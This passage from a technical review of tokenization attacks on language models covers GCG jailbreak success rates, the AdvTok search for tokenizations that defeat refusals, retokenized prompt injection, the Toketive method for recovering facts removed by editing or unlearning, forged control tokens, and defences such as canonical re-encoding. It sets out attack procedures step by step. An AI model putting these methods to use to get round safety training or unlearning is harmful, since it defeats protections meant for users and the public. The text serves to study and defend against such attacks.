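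When Beyer and colleagues allowed tokens with non-ASCII characters, GCG had more choices, but its attack success rate on Llama 3.1 8B fell from 77 to 73 percent. They used 100 HarmBench requests, so each figure has a margin of error of about 8 points, and the drop could be chance.

GCG also minimizes a loss that is only a proxy for harmful compliance. The lowest loss over all ID sequences is at most the lowest loss over reachable ones, but a lower loss doesn't always produce a more harmful answer. When Geisler and colleagues replaced the fixed target with a judge-based objective, GCG's ASR rose from 35 to 73 percent on Llama 3 8B and from 32 to 56 percent on Llama 2 7B. With the fixed target, even a perfect search over all ID sequences could therefore have a lower ASR than a search over text.

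### How much corrected tokenization raised measured success

The largest reported effect comes from *AdversariaLLM*, whose corrected version of GCG reached an ASR up to 28 percent higher than existing implementations with the same model weights, requests and attack algorithm. The comparison used Llama 2 7B and the HarmBench requests that don't involve copyright. The ASR is cumulative, with the current prompt tested at every step.

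This 28 percent could mean percentage points or a relative increase. If the older code had an ASR of 50 percent, the corrected version would have 78 percent if the increase is in percentage points and 64 percent if it is relative. *AdversariaLLM* doesn't specify which, but it probably means percentage points, because a related paper by Beyer and colleagues, with several of the same authors, uses "%" that way. That paper describes a fall from 0.85 to 0.77 as 8 percent and one from 0.85 to 0.71 as 14 percent, whereas the relative falls would be about 9 and 16 percent.

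We don't know how much of this increase comes from the round-trip filter, because the corrected version also handles whitespace and end-of-turn tokens differently. Beyer and colleagues also report a 28 percent difference for GCG on Llama 2 7B, but they attribute it entirely to incorrect handling of whitespace. Both papers seem to describe the same experiment. If they do, the filter may have contributed little or nothing.

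The direction of the change fits this explanation. A stricter filter alone could easily lower the measured ASR, because it removes candidates and, under ID scoring, also removes successes that no text could produce. Correctly aligned whitespace makes the target easier to reach, so it should raise the measured ASR.

### The effect of the filter alone

Beyer and colleagues come closest to isolating the filter. They ran GCG on Llama 3.1 8B and changed a few details of the implementation, with these cumulative success rates:

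| Chat template | Filter | Number format of the model | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's | strict | 16-bit | 77% |
| Meta's | nanoGCG's | 16-bit | 78% |
| Meta's | non-ASCII tokens allowed | 16-bit | 73% |
| Meta's | strict | 8-bit | 71% |
| Hugging Face's | strict | 16-bit | 85% |
| no system message | strict | 16-bit | 47% |

The first two rows differ only in the filter. Replacing the strict filter, which also excludes control tokens, with nanoGCG's changed the result by one request in 100, far less than the sampling error, so the experiment gives no sign of a large difference between the two filters on this model. It doesn't show what would happen without a filter, because both remove most unreachable candidates. If the program scored token IDs, the 78 percent may include some attacks that a user couldn't type.

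The template had a larger effect in the same table, where the ASR was 8 points higher with Hugging Face's default than with the template that Meta recommends. However, the table lists the strict filter for the 85 percent run, while according to the paper's text that run used the filter from the original GCG code. If the text is right, the two runs differ in the filter as well as the template, so the template may not account for the whole difference.

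Comparing different attacks doesn't isolate the effect of round-trip handling, because the attacks also differ in other ways. In Geisler and colleagues' results with the usual target, PGD, which re-encodes every candidate, had a higher attack success rate than GCG on Llama 3 8B (57% against 35%) and a lower one on Llama 2 7B (17% against 32%). But PGD ran for 5,000 steps and optimized 25 tokens on each side of the request, while GCG ran for 500 steps and optimized a 20-token suffix.

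There seems to be no published experiment that runs the same search with and without a round-trip filter and scores the results as text. Such an experiment would need three figures. The following numbers are again invented:

| Search | Scored as | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | IDs | 60% |
| No filter | text | 45% |
| Conversation filter | text | 52% |

The filtered search needs only one score because re-encoding doesn't change its token IDs. In this example, re-encoding lowers the unfiltered search's success rate by 15 points, from 60 to 45 percent, and filtering raises the text-only attacker's rate by 7 points, to 52 percent. A paper that reported 60 percent as the risk from typed attacks would overstate what the filtered search achieves by 8 points, and reporting 45 percent would understate it by 7. Both searches would need to evaluate the same number of candidates, because otherwise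 the 7-point gain could partly reflect a difference in search budget.

### Which figure applies to which attacker

For a hosted model that accepts only messages, the relevant ASR is measured on text with the provider's template. The same applies when an attacker develops a suffix on one model and sends it to another with a different tokenizer, because the second model's IDs stand for different fragments and only the text can carry over. Beyer and colleagues restrict their threat model to reachable sequences accordingly.

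Someone who runs an open-weight model can submit the IDs directly, so the ID figure describes a real capability. This attacker can also try the re-encoded text and keep whichever works, which raises the total in the first example to 60 + 3 = 63 percent. Access to the weights also lets the attacker fine-tune the model to comply, which Beyer and colleagues include in their threat model as a separate kind of attack.

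Some attacks leave the text of a request unchanged. The attack in *Adversarial Tokenization* (Geh et al.), for example, changes only how the request is split into tokens. Decoding and re-encoding it restores the request's canonical tokenization, so the attack success rate measured on text is the rate at which the model complies with the original request.

Researchers may also have good reasons to send token IDs directly to a model. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (2026) studies prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads while working for someone else. It sends raw token IDs to four families of open-weight models to control exactly what each model receives. It compares conditions on the same model and attack, and doesn't rank the model families. Researchers who wanted to use these results to estimate how often a deployed agent would follow injected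 text would need to check that the deployed system can produce those IDs.

Comparing an ASR measured on token IDs with one measured on text can make a defence appear to work when it has no effect. Suppose an undefended model has a published ASR of 60 percent, measured on IDs, and a researcher measures 45 percent for a defended model on text. If the undefended model's ASR would also have been 45 percent on text, the 15-point difference comes entirely from the change in scoring.

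### What to report

A comparable ASR needs a description of the input as well as the attack's name and the model's name:

- **Access and scoring.** Authors should state whether the attacker can submit IDs or only text, and whether the score comes from the optimized IDs or from the re-encoded conversation. If they score IDs, they should also give the share of final sequences that are unreachable. Scoring the same attacks as text and reporting the requests lost and gained would give readers both figures.
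- **Filter and budget.** The report should describe which part of the conversation the filter encodes, what it compares, and what the program does when it rejects a candidate. The number of candidates evaluated is more informative than the number sampled.
- **Template and software.** The exact template, system message and inserted date all affect the input. In *ASCII Attack*, ten of the eleven models had a template in the model file, but Gemma 4 31B took its template from the program that ran it. The paper therefore advises recording that program's version. The version of the tokenizer library matters for the same reason.
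- **Precision.** Beyer and colleagues' ASR fell from 77 to 71 percent when they stored the model's weights as 8-bit integers, so authors should report the number format too.
- **Counting.** A cumulative ASR over all steps isn't comparable with one for the final prompt alone. Answer length also matters. GCG's ASR on Llama 3 8B was 29 percent in Geisler and colleagues' tests when the model generated 128 tokens and 35 percent when it generated 512.
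- **Uncertainty.** Authors should give the number of requests and a confidence interval, and explain how they selected the requests if they used only part of a dataset.

HarmBench's convention specifies some of these choices. As Geisler and colleagues describe it, the model generates 512 tokens, always choosing the most probable one. A judge based on Llama 2 13B scores the answer after the program cuts it to 512 tokens as counted by the judge's tokenizer. The judge therefore reads a re-encoded answer, and if its tokenizer splits the text more finely than the attacked model's, the end of a long answer may be cut off.

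Whether others can check an ASR later depends on which results were stored. *AdversariaLLM* describes JailbreakBench, another benchmark for such attacks, as storing all the settings needed to repeat a run. *AdversariaLLM* itself saves the token IDs along with the messages, answers and judge's scores, so another researcher can re-encode the conversation and see which successes depended on unreachable sequences.

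Beyer and colleagues recommend that attack programs keep their working state as a string that a user could submit in a chat. Combining that string with the target system's template prevents most of the problem.

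## Attacks that change only the tokenization

An attacker who can submit token IDs can attack a model without adding a suffix or rewording the request. In *Adversarial Tokenization*, Geh and colleagues searched for tokenizations of harmful requests that a model would answer instead of refusing. The attack works because retokenizing a request disrupts the model's refusal more often than its understanding of the request. A later attack also changes only the tokenization, and recovers facts that developers had edited out of a model.

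### Distance between tokenizations

A request has too many tokenizations to test them all, so Geh and colleagues grouped them by their distance from the canonical one. They adapted edit distance, which counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into another. In their version, each insertion adds one to the distance and each deletion adds nothing. Changing abc to a|bc in the toy tokenizer requires deleting abc and inserting a and bc, so the distance is 2. The reverse change requires only one insertion, so the distance depends on the direction.

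The paper doesn't keep to this definition. An appendix puts ca|me|l and came|l at distance two because it counts a deletion and a substitution, as ordinary edit distance does. The same appendix also gives a shortcut formula, which counts the token boundaries that one tokenization has and the other lacks. The three methods disagree even on "abc":

| From | To | Tokens inserted | Ordinary edit distance | Boundaries removed |
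|---|---|---|---|---|
| abc | a, bc | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| a, bc | abc | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| a, bc | ab, c | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| abc | a, b, c | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| a, b, c | abc | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Counting the boundaries added instead of those removed gives 1, 0, 1, 2 and 0, which doesn't match the other columns either. Geh and colleagues describe distance on their project page as insertions or substitutions. That agrees with the insertion count, because a substitution is an uncounted deletion followed by an insertion.

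The experiments on distance probably use the insertion count, since the sampling algorithm implements it. To draw tokenizations at distance k, the algorithm makes k + 1 copies of the diagram of tokenizations, numbered from k down to 0. An arrow stays within its copy if the canonical tokenization has the same token in the same place, and otherwise leads to the next copy down, so a path from the start of copy k to the end of copy 0 contains exactly k new tokens. For "abc", the paths for a|bc and ab|c start in copy 2, and the path for a|b|c starts in copy 3. The algorithm counts the paths and samples them with equal probability, as in the original diagram.

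It is possible to sample uniformly at a fixed distance quickly because deletions don't add to the distance. Geh and colleagues know of no fast way to do this when every operation adds to the distance, and they suspect that the problem is then NP-hard.

### Meaning and compliance as the distance grows

To test whether models still understood the text, Geh and colleagues wrote 15 multiple-choice questions of similar length, five at each of three difficulty levels. An easy one asks for the capital of France. At each distance, they sampled 128 tokenizations of a question and checked which of the four canonically tokenized answers had the highest probability. They tested Llama 3 (1 billion parameters), Gemma 2 (2 billion) and OLMo 2 (7 billion).

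Accuracy fell smoothly with distance from the canonical tokenization, and tokenizations close to it lost little. The test had only 15 questions, each worth 6.7 percentage points, so it is better evidence of the trend than of the exact accuracy at any distance. Much of the meaning also survived in the larger benchmarks described earlier.

The next experiment used one harmful request instead of the questions. At each distance, the researchers sampled 16 tokenizations and generated 32 answers to each, or 512 answers per distance. StrongREJECT, an automatic judge, scored every answer from 0 to 1. It gives high scores only to answers that help with the request, so a vague answer scores low even if it doesn't refuse.

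The canonical tokenization tended to have the lowest scores. OLMo 2's scores seemed to rise over the whole range of distances, while Llama 3's rose and then fell. Geh and colleagues suggest that Llama 3 gradually loses the meaning of the request at large distances and OLMo 2 retains it more reliably. Zheng and colleagues found the opposite in their benchmarks, where OLMo-2-7B lost more than Llama-3.1-8B. But their Llama model was eight times as large as the one Geh and colleagues used, so the two results may be compatible. The curves also come from a single request, and other requests could produce different shapes.

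### The greedy search

Random sampling finds a successful tokenization only by chance, so Geh and colleagues also wrote a search program, AdvTok. Like GCG, it tries to make a target answer likely. Let r be the target, v a tokenization of the request and q any text that comes before the request. AdvTok looks for the v that maximizes

P(r | q, v)

GCG can put any tokens in its suffix, whereas AdvTok can only choose among tokenizations of one fixed string. Finding the best of these exactly is NP-hard, so the program improves a tokenization through small changes:

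1. It starts from a random tokenization of the request.
2. It lists the neighbourhood of the current tokenization, defined as all tokenizations at a distance of exactly two.
3. It picks 128 neighbours at random.
4. It computes P(r | q, v) for each and moves to the one with the highest value.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 for a set number of rounds.

Starting from the canonical tokenization gave worse results than starting from a random one. The published procedure always moves to the best sampled neighbour, even if it is worse than the current tokenization. Testing only 128 neighbours saves time but can miss better ones, so the reported results are a lower bound on what the full search would find.

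Geh and colleagues proved that the neighbourhood grows at most with the square of the number of tokens. Suppose the current tokenization has m tokens and no vocabulary entry is longer than c characters. One insertion can replace a run of neighbouring tokens with a single longer token. A run can start at m places and contain at most c tokens, so there are at most m × c such replacements. Two replacements can produce at most about (m × c)² tokenizations, which is 40,000 for 20 tokens and a limit of 10 characters. Other changes, such as splitting one token in two, add a number of tokenizations that grows only in proportion to m. Real neighbourhoods are much smaller than the bound because the vocabulary lacks most of the merged strings.

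A second proposition is that the search can reach any tokenization from any other. Every vocabulary entry longer than one character comes from merging shorter ones, so the search can undo merges until only characters remain and then apply the merges that produce the target tokenization.

The proof gives each merge a distance of two, which is correct for ordinary edit distance. But under the insertion count, a merge has a distance of one and falls outside the neighbourhood. The string "ab" is a counterexample in the toy tokenizer. Its only tokenizations are ab and a|b, and getting from a|b to ab takes one insertion, so a|b has no neighbours and the search can't leave it. Including tokenizations at distance one would repair the proof. The gap probably matters little for long requests, where the search can make two merges in one step.

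Even with that repair, the proposition shows only that a path exists. A greedy search may never follow it, because the path can pass through tokenizations that make the target less likely.

### Results against other attacks

Geh and colleagues ran AdvTok on the same three models with three sets of harmful requests: AdvBench (520 requests), Malicious (100) and Masterkey (45). They compared it with GCG and two other attacks that change the text. AutoDAN uses a genetic algorithm to write text before and after the request, repeatedly varying and recombining the most successful versions. FFA uses fixed templates, such as a scene from a science-fiction story, to disguise the purpose of the request.

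They also combined AdvTok with each of these attacks by inserting the tokenization it had already found for the request, without a new search. The table gives the average StrongREJECT scores on AdvBench:

| Attack | Llama 3 | Gemma 2 | OLMo 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (canonical request) | .023 | .020 | .015 |
| GCG | .073 | .170 | .044 |
| AutoDAN | .060 | .429 | .239 |
| FFA | .022 | .109 | .447 |
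| AdvTok | .275 | .150 | .214 |
| GCG and AdvTok | .113 | .167 | .236 |
| AutoDAN and AdvTok | .099 | .390 | .670 |
| FFA and AdvTok | .041 | .250 | .458 |

AdvTok multiplied the canonical score by 12 on Llama 3, by 7.5 on Gemma 2 and by 14 on OLMo 2. On Llama 3, it was the strongest single attack for all three sets of requests, scoring .517 on Malicious and .451 on Masterkey. On the other two models, another attack scored higher on every set. FFA scored highest on all three sets for OLMo 2. For Gemma 2, AutoDAN scored highest on AdvBench and GCG scored highest on Malicious (.385, against .104 for AdvTok), while AutoDAN, GCG and AdvTok all scored between .290 and .294 on Masterkey.

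Adding AdvTok to another attack raised that attack's score in 24 of 27 cases, and all three exceptions were on Gemma 2. The highest scores in the study were .670 on AdvBench and .697 on Malicious, both from combining AutoDAN with AdvTok on OLMo 2. On Llama 3, every combination scored lower than AdvTok alone. Geh and colleagues suggest that Llama 3's safety training included known attacks of the other kinds, so the text of those attacks may have made a refusal more likely.

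Some combinations may also have scored lower because the model misunderstood the request. In one example from the paper, Llama 3 responded to a combination of GCG and AdvTok by describing a harmless system, neither refusing nor complying. Since StrongREJECT scores depend on how useful an answer is, a lower average doesn't necessarily mean more refusals.

A second judge, GPT-4o mini, scored answers from 1 to 5, and the paper's attack success rate counts only answers that scored 5. On AdvBench, AdvTok raised this rate from 1.1 to 23.7 percent for Llama 3, from 0.6 to 6.1 percent for Gemma 2 and from 0.3 to 10.8 percent for OLMo 2. These are percentages of individual answers, since the 27.22 percent for Llama 3 on Masterkey matches 392 of 1,440 answers but no whole number out of 45 requests. With 32 answers per request, the share of requests that received at least one harmful answer could be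 much higher.

The reported standard errors are probably too small. For Llama 3 on Masterkey, the score is .451 with a standard error of .007, which is about what 1,440 independent answers would give. But the answers come from only 45 requests, and answers to the same request tend to be similar.

The tokenizations that AdvTok found for the chat models also worked against two safety classifiers, which are separate models trained to flag harmful requests. Both classifiers missed more requests with these tokenizations than with the canonical ones.

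### Prompt injection

In another experiment, an attacker appends an instruction to a user's harmless request. The attacker can't change the request, which keeps its canonical tokenization. The instruction tells the model to ignore everything else and print an offensive sentence. Geh and colleagues combined 11 requests, 8 versions of the instruction and 5 sentences into 440 cases and generated 64 answers for each. One request appears twice in their list, so only 400 cases are distinct.

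An attack counted as successful if the answer contained the sentence and none of the phrases on a list of typical refusals. AdvTok's tokenizations of the instruction succeeded more often than the canonical one on all three models. The scoring misses some successes because models often censored or misspelled the offensive words. The list of refusal phrases also includes common phrases like "do not" and "legal", which can occur in answers that comply.

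To use AdvTok, an attacker needs unusual access: they must be able to insert token IDs between the tokenizer and the model. Someone who hides an instruction in a web page or an email controls only the text, and the system that reads it chooses the tokens.

### How fair the comparison is

These experiments used small models. The largest has seven billion parameters, and the strongest result for AdvTok comes from a Llama 3 model with one billion. A larger model might understand more of the distant tokenizations, which could make the attack stronger, or it might recognize a harmful request in more of them and refuse. The experiments don't show which effect would be greater.

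Geh and colleagues ran GCG for only 100 steps, whereas Geisler and colleagues ran it for 500. Geh and colleagues report that the loss in their runs usually fell below 0.5, so the search had made considerable progress, but more steps might still have raised GCG's scores. To match AdvTok on AdvBench, GCG would have had to almost quadruple its score on Llama 3 and raise it from .044 to .214 on OLMo 2.

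The results table also lacks a row for random tokenizations. AdvTok starts its search from a random tokenization, and the experiment with a single harmful request shows that random tokenizations alone can raise compliance. Without that baseline, it is hard to tell how much the search adds beyond random retokenization.

The attacks differ more basically in the access they need. An attacker can type a finished GCG suffix, provided it re-encodes to the same tokens, and FFA needs only a text box. AdvTok needs the model's next-token probabilities during the search and must submit the result as token IDs. Geh and colleagues acknowledge that the attack therefore can't work on hosted models that accept only strings.

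People with token-ID access can usually fine-tune the model to comply. AdvTok takes little compute and leaves the weights unchanged, but it doesn't give them answers they couldn't otherwise get. The results are more informative about safety training, because they show that a refusal can depend on how the tokenizer splits a request.

### Why refusals fail when understanding survives

A model can understand a retokenized request well enough to answer it, yet fail to refuse it. Geh and colleagues attribute this to the difference between pretraining and safety training. Pretraining covers an enormous amount of text, so a model learns to relate many different token sequences to the same meaning. The safety training that follows is a much smaller adjustment, and all its examples are canonically tokenized, so it may reduce the probability of harmful answers mainly when requests are also canonically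 tokenized.

*Adversarial [Token,iza,tion]*, a conference poster by Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck on the same work, adds that the two kinds of data differ in variety as well as size. Pretraining text is multilingual and contains typos and odd spacing. The data for later training is carefully selected, mostly in one language and well written. The poster concludes that developers might need to include safety training in pretraining, or include some of the messiness of pretraining data in later training.

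Another possible explanation is that a model refuses less reliably whenever a request looks different from its safety training examples, whether in its tokens, spelling or language. If so, fixing tokenization alone would not stop attacks that use other kinds of unfamiliar input.

Both explanations imply that safety training doesn't generalize far enough, but they suggest different remedies. If the cause is the small amount of safety training, more of it should make refusals more robust, even if all the examples stay in canonical form. If the cause is unfamiliarity, varying how the examples are tokenized should help more than adding more of them.

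Most of the results fit both explanations. Compliance could rise with distance because distant tokenizations are rare in safety training or because they are stranger in general. However, the Llama 3 results count against the broadest version of the second explanation. FFA's templates are an unusual way to make a request, yet the AdvBench score was .022 with them and .023 without an attack. A weaker version is still possible, because safety training may have included such templates and made them familiar.

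Zheng and colleagues' study of training stages is a problem for the first explanation. Models learned to answer non-canonical prompts with normal text mainly during supervised fine-tuning, which also uses little data compared with pretraining. A small amount of later training can therefore affect behaviour on tokenizations that it doesn't contain. The explanation would need a reason why helpful answers carry over to other tokenizations better than refusals do.

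A useful experiment would compare retokenized requests with misspelled ones that reduce a model's accuracy on harmless questions by the same amount. If both raised compliance equally, the result would support the general explanation. If retokenization raised it more, part of the cause would have to be specific to tokens. Another experiment could train copies of one model on the same number of safety examples, either all canonical or in varied tokenizations, and test each copy on both retokenized and misspelled requests. *Adversarial Tokenization* includes neither experiment.

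### Edited facts that return

Besides safety training, developers can adjust a trained model through model editing, which replaces one learned fact with another, or unlearning, which tries to remove a fact. Many methods locate the layers that seem to store the fact and change only some of the weights there. In *The Tokens Remember*, Baser, Nawal and colleagues (2026) tested whether such changes still hold when the same prompt text is tokenized differently.

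In one of their examples, an edited Llama 3 completed the canonically tokenized prompt "The novel 1984 was written by" with George R.R. Martin. One non-canonical tokenization of the same prompt brought back the original answer, George Orwell, and another produced Michael Moorcock.

Baser and colleagues tested six editing or unlearning techniques on five models with 8 to 13 billion parameters (Llama 3, Llama 3.1, Tulu 3, Tulu 3.1 and OLMo 2) and six datasets of facts, for a total of 180 combinations. They used only facts that the unmodified model completed correctly when the prompt had its canonical tokenization. For each prompt they drew 30 random non-canonical tokenizations, and the models always chose the most probable next token. They counted a tokenization as bypassing the edit or unlearning if the old answer appeared in the completion.

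On average, 38.6 percent of the tokenizations did so. The rate ranged from 19.7 percent, for an editing method called AlphaEdit on OLMo 2, to 58.9 percent, for an unlearning method on Tulu 3.1, although the paper's text gives the maximum as 57 percent.

These rates are per tokenization, not per fact. If each tokenization had an independent 38.6 percent chance of success, there would be a 91 percent chance that at least one of five attempts would bring back the old answer. The real figure is probably lower, because most tokenizations are likely to fail for some facts and succeed for others.

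Even without an edit, a new tokenization doesn't always produce the old answer. For Llama 3 and facts about real authors, 70.1 percent of the tokenizations gave the old, correct answer before the edit. After an edit with the MEMIT method, 43.8 percent still gave it, so more than half of the answers that the edit could have removed remained. Another 29.7 percent gave the new answer, and 26.5 percent gave neither.

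Part of the bypass rate could come from edits that also failed in canonical form. Baser and colleagues restricted their later tests to edits that made the new answer more probable than the old one, but they don't describe doing this for the bypass rates.

### Finding and reconstructing the old answer

An attacker who sees several answers to the same prompt doesn't know which of them is the old one, or whether anyone has edited the fact at all. Baser and colleagues therefore built an attack called Toketive, which needs the released model's weights and internal activations but not the original model. It works in four steps:

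1. It runs the canonical prompt and records the answer, along with the model's internal vector for the last token of the subject, taken a third of the way through the layers.
2. It samples other tokenizations and measures how similar their vectors are to the recorded one, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction.
3. To detect a change, it collects 20 tokenizations with a similarity between 0.3 and 0.5. If fewer than 10 percent of them repeat the canonical answer, it classifies the fact as modified.
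4. To recover the old answer, it collects 50 tokenizations with a similarity of at least 0.7, discards those that repeat the canonical answer, and ranks the remaining answers by how often they occur.

The third step works because a fact from the original training usually survives in some of the distant tokenizations, while an edited answer attached to the canonical prompt often disappears in nearly all of them. The fourth step uses closer tokenizations, which are more likely to keep the prompt's meaning.

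Baser and colleagues found that internal similarity predicts better than edit distance whether an unmodified model will still answer correctly under a given tokenization. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, internal similarity scored between 0.68 and 0.85 at separating tokenizations that keep the correct answer from those that lose it, while edit distance scored between 0.53 and 0.67. Two tokenizations at the same distance from the canonical one can therefore have very different effects inside the model, so results that group tokenizations by distance alone warrant caution.

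Detection had an average F1 score of 84.2 percent. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged facts that really were modified, with recall, the share of modified facts that the attack flagged:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The best alternative, which selected tokenizations by edit distance, had an F1 of 66.7 percent. That is a weak baseline, because a program that flags everything gets the same score. Each fact appears once in modified and once in unmodified form, so such a program has a precision of 50 percent and a recall of 100 percent. Toketive clearly does better in most settings, but for Tulu 3.1 and a set of general world facts, it found only 45 percent of the modified facts.

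The old answer was the most frequent candidate for 60.9 percent of facts and among the top five for 74.5 percent. With randomly chosen tokenizations, it was among the top five for 36.9 percent. Baser and colleagues chose the thresholds on one combination of model, dataset and technique and used the same ones for the other 179, so the results don't depend on tuning for each case.

The attack matters most when the original model is no longer available. If people downloaded the original before the developer released an edited version, anyone with the old copy can query it instead of attacking the edited one.

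### The cost of covering more tokenizations

A developer could try to close the gap by applying the edit to other tokenizations as well. Baser and colleagues tested this on Llama 3 with MEMIT. After the ordinary edit, a program searched for a tokenization that still produced the old answer, applied MEMIT to that tokenization too, and repeated the process. They also tried fine-tuning, which adjusts all of the model's weights instead of a selected part. To measure side effects, they recorded how much the probabilities of the original answers to closely related facts changed, relative to an ordinary MEMIT edit:

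| Method | Bypass rate | Change to related facts |
|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 32% | 1.0× |
| MEMIT, two rounds | 14% | 3.3× |
| MEMIT, three rounds | 9% | 6.7× |
| MEMIT, four rounds | 4% | 8.6× |
| Fine-tuning | 8% | 5.2× |

Four rounds removed most of the bypasses but caused 8.6 times as much change to related facts. If the first round is the ordinary edit, as the published procedure indicates, the later rounds added at most three tokenizations, but the old answer also disappeared for most other tokenizations. The edit may have spread to similar token sequences, or repeated editing may have damaged the model's knowledge of the whole subject, which is plausible given the large side effects.

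Baser and colleagues leave fine-tuning out of their main experiments partly because of its side effects. In their figures, however, fine-tuning has a lower bypass rate and smaller side effects than three rounds of MEMIT. It is clearly worse only when compared with one or two rounds.

The experiment used one model and 1,000 pairs of facts chosen because the model represents them almost identically. Side effects on less closely related facts could be smaller. The figures are relative, so it is unclear whether 8.6 times the usual change would be noticeable in ordinary use.

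Each fine-tuning run trained the model for at most 25 steps on a single prompt and answer, yet the old answer came back in only 8 percent of other tokenizations. Since so little training can carry over to tokenizations it didn't include, the amount of training data is a less convincing explanation on its own for why refusals fail. But the training also changed the model's answers about related facts. Safety training that spread in the same way might make a model refuse harmless requests on similar subjects as well as retokenized harmful ones.

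## Defences that act on the tokenization

A service can control which token sequences reach its model. It can re-encode all input canonically, refuse input that isn't canonical, or replace the tokenization with a random one. In the toy tokenizer, the options work like this:

| Defence | A caller submits the IDs for a, bc | A user types "abc" |
|---|---|---|
| Canonical re-encoding | The model receives abc | The model receives abc |
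| Rejection | The service refuses the request | The model receives abc |
| Random re-tokenization | The model receives a random tokenization, such as ab, c | The model receives a random tokenization, such as a, b, c |

Re-encoding and rejection work against attacks that enter as token IDs, and they do not change typed text. Random re-tokenization is meant to stop typed suffixes such as those GCG finds, but it changes how every user's input is tokenized.

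### Accepting text or re-encoding IDs

The simplest defence is to accept only text, as many hosted models already do. Geh and colleagues point out that this takes token-level access away from people who need it for fine-tuning or computing embeddings. Some software for serving open-weight models also accepts token IDs. In *Nameless Tokenization*, a study of forged control tokens, Yang, Jang and Lim (2026) sent all their test prompts this way to vLLM, a widely used inference server. Whether outsiders can do the same depends on how an operator exposes the server.

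A service can keep accepting token IDs but decode every submitted sequence and encode the text again. An attack that changes only the tokenization then has the same effect as submitting the request as text.

Geh and colleagues write that this solves the problem completely if the tokenizer is bijective, meaning that texts and token sequences correspond one to one, but they object that most deployed tokenizers are not bijective. In Gemma 2, for example, IDs 330 and 235317 both decode to "q". They count 8,381 such pairs in Gemma 2, 121,995 in OLMo 2 and 309,862 in Llama 3.

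The objection doesn't hold as stated. Re-encoding only requires that the tokenizer is exact and always returns the same sequence for the same text. If whole sequences corresponded one to one with texts, every text would have a single tokenization and there would be no attack to defend against. Pairs of tokens with the same text don't weaken the defence either. Suppose the toy vocabulary had a second token for "b", with ID 7. A caller could submit a|7|c, but it would decode to "abc", and the encoder would return abc as usual. This would discard only the caller's choice of "b", which the defence is supposed to remove.

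### What the pair counts contain

The pair counts also make the overlap look larger than it is. If k tokens decode to the same string, they form k(k − 1)/2 pairs, so one large group can account for most of a total. This group is probably the tokens that hold part of a character, since each decodes to the replacement character � on its own.

Gemma 2's total fits this explanation closely. *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (2026) divides the 256 possible byte tokens into 128 for ASCII characters, 115 that occur only inside longer characters and 13 that valid UTF-8 never contains. The 128 tokens in the last two groups all decode to �, which gives 128 × 127 / 2 = 8,128 pairs. If the vocabulary also has an ordinary token for �, then 129 tokens decode to it, which gives 8,256 pairs. The remaining 125 pairs in Gemma 2's total are close to the number of ASCII byte tokens. *Fishing for Magikarp*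 found that Gemma's vocabulary includes both the ASCII byte tokens and ordinary tokens for the same characters, which probably explains the two tokens for "q".

Llama 3 has more pairs (309,862) than vocabulary entries (128,256), but as few as 788 tokens (0.6 percent of the vocabulary) could produce them. For OLMo 2, 495 tokens would be enough. Special tokens could form another group if the decoder omits them, because they would all decode to an empty string. Geh and colleagues don't break down their totals, so this account is a reconstruction.

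Tokens counted as clashing when decoded separately may not clash in a real sequence. In Firestone and colleagues' example, the two tokens for the letter अ decode correctly together. A service that re-encodes input therefore has to decode all of it at once, or it will damage ordinary text in Hindi and many other languages.

### What re-encoding loses

Re-encoding loses information in some sequences. If a model's answer stops in the middle of a character, perhaps because it reached a length limit, and a program sends the IDs back for the model to continue, re-encoding replaces the unfinished character with �. Tokenizers that normalize text may also change characters. Re-encoding also removes useful tokenizations, such as the grouping of digits from the right that nearly doubled Llama's accuracy at arithmetic.

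Special tokens are a more serious problem, because re-encoding can turn ordinary tokens that spell an end-of-turn marker into the real marker.

Yang and colleagues audited 256 chat tokenizers from the most downloaded text-generation models on a public site. All of them converted the written form of a control token in a user's message into the reserved ID. The usual remedy is a setting that makes the encoder split special tokens like ordinary text, but 56.6 percent of the tokenizers remained vulnerable with it on. The setting affects only tokens that the developers registered as special, and many had not registered the markers around tool calls and reasoning. With the setting on, 84.7 percent of Qwen tokenizers were still vulnerable, compared with none from Meta, Google or OpenAI.

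Their alternative first fills the chat template with placeholders, finds the control markers that come from the template itself, and inserts their IDs directly. An encoder without a table of special tokens then processes the remaining text, so no message can produce a reserved ID. It encodes each stretch between markers as a whole, which preserves merges between a message and the template's ordinary text. On prompts without an attack, the token sequences were identical to the standard ones.

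An encoder without the reserved IDs prevents forged IDs but doesn't stop text that only looks like a turn boundary. Averaged over five models, a forged user turn carrying an injected instruction succeeded 99.9 percent of the time with the standard encoder and 92.8 percent with the new one. The rate fell from 33.1 to 7.4 percent for forged tool results but rose from 46.9 to 68.0 percent for forged system messages. The new encoder helped more when the system message told the model to treat the user's text as data. With that instruction, forged user turns on Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 98.3 percent of the time with the standard encoder and 50.0 percent with the new one.

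The guarantee doesn't cover services that accept token IDs from callers, since a caller can include the reserved IDs. Such a service could accept IDs only for the content of each message, decode them to text, and add the template itself. If it accepts a complete conversation as one sequence, it has no way to distinguish genuine end-of-turn markers from forged ones.

### Rejecting or flagging non-canonical input

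A service can instead compare each submitted sequence with its re-encoded version and, if they differ, refuse the request or alert an operator. This avoids silently changing the input, and a mismatch warns the operator of a possible attack. As with the filters in attack programs, the comparison must cover the whole conversation.

The main difficulty is that harmless input can also be non-canonical. Programs that send a model's earlier answers back as token IDs keep the tokenization the model generated, whether or not it is canonical. In Dong and Qin's tests, up to 5.2 percent of answers changed when re-encoded. At that rate, if each answer changed independently, a conversation containing ten answers would trigger a false alarm 41 percent of the time. Programs that encode each message separately and join the IDs can cause further false alarms, even when each message is canonical on its own.

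Counting how many tokens change would avoid most of these alarms, since re-encoding changed at most about one token in 1,250 in the same tests. An adversarial tokenization usually changes far more. Geh and colleagues show that the number of tokenizations peaks at a distance from the canonical one of around half the text's length in characters, so a random tokenization of a 100-character request typically contains about 50 tokens that the canonical one lacks. The service should measure the share of changed tokens within each message, because a short request hardly affects the average over a long conversation.

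An attacker who knows the threshold can limit the search to tokenizations below it. It is unclear how much this would weaken the attack, because the experiment that measured compliance at different distances used only one harmful request.

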